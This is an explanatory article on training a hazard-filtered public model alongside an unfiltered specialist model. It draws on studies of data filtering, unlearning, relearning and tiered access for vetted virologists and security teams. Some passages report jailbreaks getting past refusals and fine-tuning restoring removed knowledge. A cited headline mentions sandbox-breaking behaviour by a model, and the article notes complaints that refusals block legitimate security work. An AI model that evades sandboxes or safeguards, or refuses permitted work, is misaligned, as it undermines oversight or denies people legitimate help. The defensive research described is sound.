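# Building an unfiltered specialist model alongside a hazard-filtered public model

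## Why would a developer keep two versions of one model?

Some of the text used to train large language models contains dual-use knowledge, such as advanced virology or ways to exploit software flaws, which can be used to protect people or to harm them. A developer worried about misuse can remove documents on these subjects before training. The resulting filtered model is safer to offer to the public because it was not trained on the hazardous material. For the same reason, it is a poor assistant to virologists and security researchers, who need that material for defensive work. The developer may therefore want a second version, a specialist model that has this knowledge and is available only to vetted users.

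Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a biosecurity laboratory whose vetted staff want to discuss advanced virology with a model, perhaps while working on a vaccine. The public uses the same model for homework, code and letters, and the developer would prefer that nobody there could get the virology out of it. The laboratory is hypothetical, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it to explain a research method that it has not applied to any model in production. But a developer whose only tool is filtering would still need a separate training run for each version, which Anthropic calls prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

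A developer can control the knowledge in a model, which requests it answers, and who may use it. The knowledge depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so filtering the training data changes it. Developers can also restrict the model's answers without removing that knowledge, by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers. They control who may use the model through accounts and identity checks.

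*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it, and counts refusal training mostly as suppression. A model that declines a virology question may still have the answer in its weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) can bring the answer out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out a different problem with controlling access by account, which is that it works on whole models. The laboratory wants the ordinary model plus virology, but a user gets either everything the model has or a model that is weaker across the board.

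### Should access depend on who is asking?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the fullest argument for keeping two versions. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could both ask, in the same words, which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A safety system that reads only the text has to treat them the same way, so it either turns away the researcher or helps the attacker. Wybitul thinks helping the attacker is a worse error than it looks, because a person can break a plainly harmful request into pieces that each seem mundane.

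Anyone can claim to run a laboratory, so Wybitul proposes checking users with evidence from outside the conversation instead of relying on their explanations. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, each with its own check. In his example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, a moderate category requires proof of identity (under $2 per user with existing services), and a high-risk category requires a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse users without the right credential and give them the option to apply.

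Wybitul searched the topic labels of a million anonymised Claude conversations for biological keywords and found them in 0.85 percent. Even a crude system that required verification for every such query would therefore inconvenience users in fewer than one request in a hundred. The conversations came from the free and cheaper paid tiers, so the figure is a poor guide to the burden on a research institute, where the share would presumably be far higher.

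The argument assumes that vetting works, which requires credentials that are hard to fake and that indicate something about the holder's purpose. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder can handle dangerous material responsibly, but it is weaker evidence of what the holder intends. Wybitul also concedes that some countries don't issue equivalent certificates, which could shut out legitimate researchers, and that linking real names to questions creates a surveillance risk.

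Keeping two versions also assumes that knowledge can be separated into categories. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an encouraging precedent. Its schedules list precursors as well as finished agents, so experts have done this kind of sorting at least once. But some harmful applications may depend on concepts that harmless work also needs, and then no way of categorizing knowledge would help much.

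Siddiqui and colleagues would draw the line differently. They define capability control as hard limits that hold regardless of context, and their example of something a model should give nobody is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. This conflicts with Wybitul's view less than it first appears to, since he is concerned with the grey zone of questions that have ordinary scientific uses. But it means a developer has to decide what the specialist model itself should lack, because vetted users who need advanced virology don't necessarily need everything the filter removed.

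A developer could keep all the knowledge in one model and put the identity check in front of it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes such a scheme for security work, in which filters block requests for exploit development from most users but let authorised researchers through. But the weights that serve the public would still hold the knowledge, and anyone who got past the filter would have access to it. Wybitul considers separate models for this reason and rates them strongly robust, because the knowledge a user isn't authorised to have is physically absent from the model. He then dismisses them as impractical, since a provider might have to train and maintain dozens. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), large firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic give every user the same weights, in large part because of cost.

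### How a model comes to know a subject

Knowing how training works helps show where the cost arises and where a developer might save some of it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

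Developers train a model in stages. The first is pretraining, which uses an enormous and varied collection of text to produce a base model with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) acknowledge in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that mid-training has no standard definition. They use the word for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised text, such as code or mathematics, into general text. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is a looser word for further training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower collection.

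Later training can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier. Liu and colleagues measure this forgetting as the rise in loss on general text held out of training. The usual remedy is rehearsal, or keeping some general text in the later training data.

Pretraining accounted for about 97 percent of the tokens used to train Olmo 3, an openly documented model, which helps explain why a developer would like to pretrain only once. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents 50 billion for the smaller of two versions. Post-training used another 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Token counts are an imperfect guide to the computing required, because some kinds of post-training need much more computing per token.

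Most leading models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two kinds of machinery. Attention lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) this block appears as a kind of lookup table:

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

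The vector x represents the text so far. Each row of K responds to some pattern in it, the function f turns the matches into strengths, and the matching rows of V raise the probability of tokens that tend to follow the pattern. This was a conjecture in 2020, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews later work in which researchers located and edited individual facts in MLP blocks. It finds strong evidence that these blocks are one place where models store facts. Other weights also matter, but the MLP blocks are a natural place for knowledge that a developer may want to remove later.

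A LoRA adapter adds knowledge or behaviour to a model by training relatively few parameters. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, while an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

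In post-hoc unlearning, the developer instead starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous subject and trains it further to do badly on a "forget" collection while keeping its performance on a "retain" collection. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which later training brought the knowledge back, sometimes by accident.

How much it matters to filter hazardous knowledge out of a model depends on who holds the weights. With closed weights, users send questions to the developer's servers and never get the model itself. With open weights, anyone can download the model and train it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that users of open models can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a developer can't recall a model after release. The main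 protection left is then to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights. Some researchers still want to give certain users of open models more access than others. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a single downloadable model that runs in a public configuration by default and unlocks restricted knowledge only for holders of a secret key.

### Measuring what a filtered model lacks

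Raw loss is awkward to compare across subjects. The same drop may come cheap on children's stories and dear on virology papers, and late in training each further reduction takes more computing than the last. Roland and colleagues, a team from the company AE Studio working with Anthropic, convert loss into training time instead. They train a baseline model of the same size on all the text, hazardous subjects included, and record its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way. Then they look up how far into that run the baseline had the same loss as the model under test. The compute ratio is that point as a fraction of the baseline's full training:

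compute ratio = L⁻¹(final loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Both losses are on held-out text about the subject. L(s) is a smooth curve for the baseline's loss at training step s, and its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline reaches a given loss. Roland and colleagues fit a power law, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), which has no floor above zero, so a model that beats the baseline can score above 1.

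Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a filtered model finishes training with the same loss on virology text that the baseline had at step 6,500. The filtered model's compute ratio on virology is 6,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.65.

Roland and colleagues got that figure, 0.65, in a small experiment on synthetic children's stories, for a model that had seen no stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". The model could score this high on an unseen topic because most of what it takes to predict such a story is grammar, common words and the ordinary shape of a story, all of which it learned from other text. When they gave a filtered model an opening about a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks show, it continued with a holiday party and baking snow cookies, and dropped the time pressure. Virology text shows a similar pattern. On a sentence about latent herpes infection, a model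 without virology is worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly any worse at predicting the rest.

So the score is unlikely ever to reach zero, and it isn't a percentage of knowledge. Because loss falls so slowly late in training, a large difference in compute ratio can correspond to a small difference in loss. If α were 0.1 and s₀ zero (round values, for illustration), a model scoring 0.65 would have a loss only about 4 percent above the baseline's. That extra loss may be concentrated in exactly the words a virologist cares about. The ratio is also relative to a baseline of the same size. As the team notes, bigger filtered models score lower on the missing subject but still contain more knowledge of it in absolute terms than small ones do.

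### Three ways to supply the laboratory

A developer with several restricted subjects has to choose a capability profile for each version, meaning the set of dual-use subjects that the version knows. Each subject is either included or left out, so N subjects allow 2^N profiles. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives the examples of four subjects, which allow 16 possible models, and sixteen, which allow 65,536. Nobody would need all of those, and the laboratory case needs two, so the objection to training each version separately is weaker there than in the papers that count every possible profile.

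The developer can train a second model from scratch on unfiltered text. It can instead teach the filtered model the missing subject afterwards, by training a full copy further or adding a LoRA adapter. Or it can train a model to store its knowledge of the subject in an auxiliary module, a removable group of weights that the developer leaves on for the laboratory and switches off or deletes for everyone else.

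The obvious criterion is cost, which includes serving the models as well as training them. A separate specialist occupies its own chips even on days when only a handful of virologists log in. The second criterion is that the specialist should perform as well as the public model outside virology, so that a laboratory doesn't have to give up the better general model to get virology. In the terms above, this means matching the public model's compute ratio on general text, and the specialist should continue to match it as the developer updates the public model.

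The third measure, tamper-resistance, is how much data and computing it takes to restore the removed knowledge by changing the weights. Roland and colleagues test it by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject and scoring it again. They describe this as a limited adversary, and expect that one with far more data would partly succeed even against a filtered model. The test applies to the public version, since the specialist model can provide virology knowledge without tampering. Protecting the specialist model depends on vetting its users and keeping its weights from being stolen.

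## What does filtering take out of the public model?

To keep virology out of a model, a developer first has to find it among hundreds of millions of documents. The public model will still learn the hazardous material if the filter misses too much of it. Removing too much makes the public model worse at ordinary biology and medicine, so more people need the specialist version.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter and trained models from scratch with and without it. They avoided truly dangerous text and instead targeted proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to build a biological weapon. They defined this knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 expert-written multiple-choice questions. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave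 the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

### A word list, then a classifier

The first stage uses a list of 6,178 scientific terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing from 15,231 of the target papers, then rechecked each one for relevance to biological risk. The team kept a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. The filter treats any document with two or more of these terms as suspect. This stage cleared 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents, and looking up words takes almost no computing power and no specialised chips.

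Suspect documents can then go to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled examples. It scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1 for how likely the chunk is to belong to the target material. The filter drops the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers set this threshold very low because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

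Preparing the labelled text, training the classifier and running it over the full dataset took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 0.83 percent of the 3.14 × 10²² operations used to train one model, so filtering adds very little computation.

The team compared a strong and a weak filter. In pretraining, both use only the word list and drop every document it flags, 8.42 percent of the total. They differ only in annealing, the team's name for mid-training, which used more scientific papers and worked instructions. There the strong filter again uses only the word list and drops 9.36 percent of documents. The weak filter also runs the flagged documents through the classifier, drops 4.96 percent of documents, and replaces them with flagged documents that the classifier cleared.

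### What the filtered models no longer knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion during annealing. The filtered models trained on some of their text twice to reach the same total. Everything else was the same, so a difference in the models' knowledge should come from the filter.

Measuring that difference took care, because a model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a "cloze" version, which never shows the model the four options together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the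 most probable one as the model's choice.

| Test (percent correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Proxy questions, cloze | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions, and on multiple choice they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The strongly filtered model scored slightly higher on multiple choice than the weakly filtered one, even though its filter removed more text, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise. To check whether the filtered model was merely unused to exam questions, the team trained it and the unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 of them. Both gained about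 two points, so the gap between them remained.

General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average probably isn't a real benefit, because it comes mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, and the unfiltered model's score on that test was 47.08 in this comparison but 51.87 in another evaluation in the same paper.

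Anthropic ran a similar experiment and found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues targeted text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six kinds of classifier and rated most of them by F1, a score that reaches 1 only when a classifier flags every hazardous document and no others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining collection, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

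Chen and colleagues tested filtering on a model they describe only as medium-sized. Its accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. The weak filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 42 percent of their model's lead over guessing on the full WMDP-Bio set, which includes guessable questions. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or benign chemistry and biology.

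A good classifier score doesn't guarantee a good filter, which may be their most useful finding. When they added the 0.96 classifier as a second step, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They had computed the F1 scores on synthetic documents, which Claude produced by answering exam questions, and they suspect that real training text was too different from these. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure their filter's accuracy on the actual training collection either, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

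### The relearning test

So far, filtering has no clear advantage over adding safeguards to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while harmless text is processed as usual. Circuit breaking lowered the score on the multiple-choice proxy questions slightly more than filtering did.

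The difference appeared when the team tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning each one on the 24,453 target papers. Training went through the papers twice, for about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs changed all the weights and two trained LoRA adapters. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

All the models improved. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the group that led the research, the circuit-breaking model was back at the unfiltered model's level after only a minor amount of this training. The filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. The researchers plot the final scores but don't give a number for the remaining gap. They call the result more than ten times better than earlier safeguards, measured by how much fine-tuning a model can withstand. Other researchers had undone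 those earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

A second test used Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. This was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective, but the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions did not change. Circuit breaking probably suppresses the knowledge without removing it, while the filtered models had little of it to recover.

EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, and expects that further training on enough good text would bring it back. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using material in the prompt. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the question came with a passage containing the answer.

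Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can learn a willingness to comply from almost any text. If that is right, virology is well suited to filtering.

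### Removing words instead of documents

A page about hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* in one sentence. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep or remove the entire page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the medical words in that sentence. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect.

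The experiments tested two versions of filtering, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the medical words stay in the model's input as context, but training never adjusts the weights to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces the words in the input.

Finding the words is harder than finding documents because nobody has large collections with every word labelled. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one theme. They selected 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They labelled a word medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring words with a weaker response. The label could then cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier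 that takes little compute to run, and ran it over the full collection.

Filtering by word did less damage than filtering by document. In models with 521 million parameters, both methods gave the same loss on medical text, but filtering by word gave a lower loss on biology.

Both kinds of filtering also had more effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to match the loss of their largest document-filtered model on medical text, and over 7,000 times less to match that of their largest model trained with word removal. These figures are roughly the inverse of the compute ratio, so they correspond to ratios of about 0.03 and 0.00014.

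Those ratios are far below the 0.65 that Roland and colleagues got for their filtered story model, but the two tests differ. Rathi and Radford removed non-medical words from their test text, so the model got no credit for predicting easy words. Loss also overstates their method's effect, as they acknowledge, because it penalises a model for failing to predict the very words that training skipped. They therefore also tested the largest models on medical questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of exam questions. On common search-engine questions about health, Claude Sonnet 4 judged answers from the word-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

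The trend with scale is encouraging for a developer of large models, but it is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, so a larger filtered model can still have more knowledge in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is much smaller than the models companies offer to the public.

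Their relearning results show a smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. They fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss, and did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after word removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and criteria for complete relearning, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to other settings.

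Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it only after 40 percent of training. A developer therefore can't train on everything first and expect the same protection from filtering the later stages.

### What else goes missing

The word list of O'Brien and colleagues includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", terms vaccine researchers use every day. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list flagged 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. Adding the classifier reduced these false positives but did not eliminate them. A random sample of documents that the weak filter removed includes a study of hepatitis B patients, a review of Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short.

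The hepatitis study, unlike the basketball tournament, might be useful to a doctor, and the general tests were poorly suited to detect that kind of loss. For the main comparison, the researchers split MMLU into a part without biology and a part with high-school and college biology. They left virology out of both because its questions overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. They therefore have no separate score for the ordinary virology that a vaccine laboratory uses. WMDP-Bio contains some of it, such as a question about which viral vectors deliver genes efficiently, a routine matter in gene therapy. The researchers wanted the public model's WMDP-Bio score to drop, but that drop is also the best available measure of what the laboratory has lost.

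In Anthropic's experiment, the amount of harmless knowledge the model lost depended on the filter's threshold. An overly strict filter affected harmless chemistry and biology first, but at the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, the loss was too small to detect.

Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents also removed a similar amount of non-medical text. Removing individual words instead kept much of that text. It still slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on subjects less related to medicine.

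The filtered models also lost everyday medical knowledge, because medicine was the stand-in for the hazard. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs below 40°F and "a Covid" below 70°F. A developer who restricted a category this broad would have a public model that was useless for common health questions, and far more users would have a legitimate reason to use the specialist version. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one.

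Filtering medical knowledge out of a model need not stop it from recognising and declining medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the model with word removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering did poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Models with word filtering had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, which could matter to a developer who wants the public model to treat several restricted subjects differently.

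### What multiple-choice questions cannot show

WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can pick out a fact. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on abilities the benchmark leaves out, such as interpreting images and using software tools. A virologist wants help designing an experiment or working out why one failed, and a nine-point change on the benchmark is likewise a poor guide to how much of that help filtering has removed.

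Scores can also rise without a gain in real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the target papers so that the biology was wrong, then trained filtered models on them, expecting the false information to reduce the models' knowledge further. Scores on the proxy questions often went up. Since the false papers shouldn't have taught the models the correct answers, the team suspects that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Some of the improvement in the relearning test could have the same cause, in which case the filtered models recovered less real knowledge than their scores imply.

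Both studies that used WMDP also started with models that had fairly little knowledge. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 53 percent on the full WMDP-Bio set, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size with far more training, scored 72 percent. In Anthropic's study, the unfiltered model scored 34 percent on the hazardous questions. A public model worth protecting would start with much more knowledge, and neither experiment measured how much of it would remain after the same filtering.

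## Could trusted users be served without a second model?

A developer could give vetted virologists what they need without building a specialist model. It could train one model on unfiltered data and relax that model's safeguards for people who pass a check. Or it could keep the filtered model and let it search a library of restricted papers when a vetted user asks a question. Either way, the developer pays for only one large training run. Anthropic and OpenAI both relaxed safeguards for vetted users in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues suggested the library only in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*.

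### One model, two levels of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations of one model with the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxed some of those safeguards in Mythos and offers direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Biologists apply through one verification program and security teams through another.

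Anthropic kept this design for version 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They also block exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points). Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests instead, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests.

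In this design, Mythos is exactly as good as Fable at law, code or letters because they are the same model, and any update applies to both. The published scores fit this. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3 percent for Mythos and 74.6 percent for Fable, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The two versions also cost the same per token. Vetted users give up some privacy because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. This could be awkward for a laboratory with confidential work.

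Anthropic makes its case for the design in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), saying that strong safeguards let it offer its most capable model to everyone, while researchers with beneficial projects can apply for more access. OpenAI puts more weight on urgency. It expects attackers to use AI for fast, fully autonomous attacks, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders need the best models before that happens. OpenAI accepts that a model with fewer safeguards carries extra risk, so it checks identities, monitors use, requires legal attestations and, since September 2026, makes individual users log in with hardware security keys.

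A developer can also correct a classifier much more easily than a training set. If a filter wrongly removes a useful study of hepatitis patients from the training text, the developer has to retrain the model to include it. When Anthropic launched this design with Fable 5, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions, some of them harmless. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60 percent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. By Anthropic's own assessment, the new safeguards are just as robust.

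### Refusals that no one can switch off

Relaxing a safeguard for one user is simple when the safeguard is a separate program. It is harder, as OpenAI found, when the developer has trained the model itself to refuse, because that training is stored in weights that all users share.

OpenAI's access program for security work, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the software that normally screens security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further to refuse less often and do better at some specialised tasks.

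OpenAI then measured how often each version completed requests for advanced security work. The public version of Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, and turning off the screening for Blue users raised this only to 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Nearly all the refusals on this test therefore came from Sol's training. To remove most of them, OpenAI had to make a second set of weights, which the single-model design was supposed to avoid.

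GPT-6 Astra had the same problem. It was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them (OpenAI, 2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI limited the model at launch to defensive work such as reviewing code, and planned to open more complex work to trusted Daybreak users later. In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers a specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks on one test of remote attacks, while Astra refused all of them even with Blue access.

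Anthropic seems to have avoided a second set of weights by relying more on its classifiers. In its tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models but still helped with dual-use security tasks. Fable has the same weights, so a person who got past its classifiers would presumably get the same help with those tasks. OpenAI's public models have trained refusals as another layer of protection behind the screening. A developer that wants that layer has to give its vetted users different weights.

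Two models are harder to keep equally capable when their weights differ. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with a 300-turn limit, though the gap narrowed at 600 turns. Using different weights can also delay the specialist model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber about two months after Astra, whereas Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day.

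OpenAI also has a specialist model for biology, GPT-Rosalind. It introduced the model in April 2026 and has since opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reports that the company fine-tuned it for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering. Its early customers included the vaccine maker Moderna.

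These specialist models are weak evidence about whether a developer can teach a filtered model what it lacks. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training Sol, which was already very good at cybersecurity and so had much of the relevant knowledge.

### The knowledge is still in the public model

The main objection to a single, fully informed model is that the public version contains all the hazardous knowledge in the specialist version. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so only its safeguards prevent it from giving the same help. Someone who stole those weights would have the specialist model without further training.

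Safeguards of this kind have failed publicly at least once. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, and that Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. But when introducing its research on removable knowledge, Anthropic conceded that developers struggle to make classifiers and refusals robust without making the model worse at harmless requests.

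Many of the complaints from security researchers are about too much blocking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that some researchers say even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that responders to a break-in at Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, had been unable to use frontier models during the response. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed that gap and called the two tiers a good first step.

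Those staff needed quick access to a capable model, and a filtered one would have been less useful during an attack because it would have known less about attacks. How soon people get access depends on how quickly and fairly a developer vets them. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's safety framework covers how capable a model is but not who may use it. That is a serious gap in a design where vetting is the main barrier between public users and the specialist model.

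The vetting also has to happen outside the conversation, as Wybitul argued. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, so the model can't reliably tell whether a user is really a virologist.

A developer could also combine tiered safeguards with filtered training text. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Filtering would limit what someone could get by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights, but relaxing the safeguards would no longer give vetted users everything they need, because the model would not have learned some of it.

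### A filtered model with a restricted library

O'Brien and colleagues mostly treat a filtered model's ability to use information in the prompt as a weakness, but they note in a footnote that it could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights closed. The developer could let the model consult databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is talking to a trusted user.

If a vetted virologist asks why a vaccine candidate is unstable, a search program finds a few relevant passages in the restricted collection and adds them to the prompt. The model uses them to write an answer. Its weights don't change, so it doesn't retain the information for the next user.

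With this approach, the specialist and the public still share one model, so it performs identically for both on other subjects. Someone who stole the weights would not get the library. A developer could keep virology and cybersecurity in separate collections with separate credentials, which would provide every capability profile without extra training. It could also add new papers the day they came out and reuse the collection with its next model.

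Supplying papers with each question adds a modest running cost. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, so 10,000 tokens of papers would add eight cents to a request.

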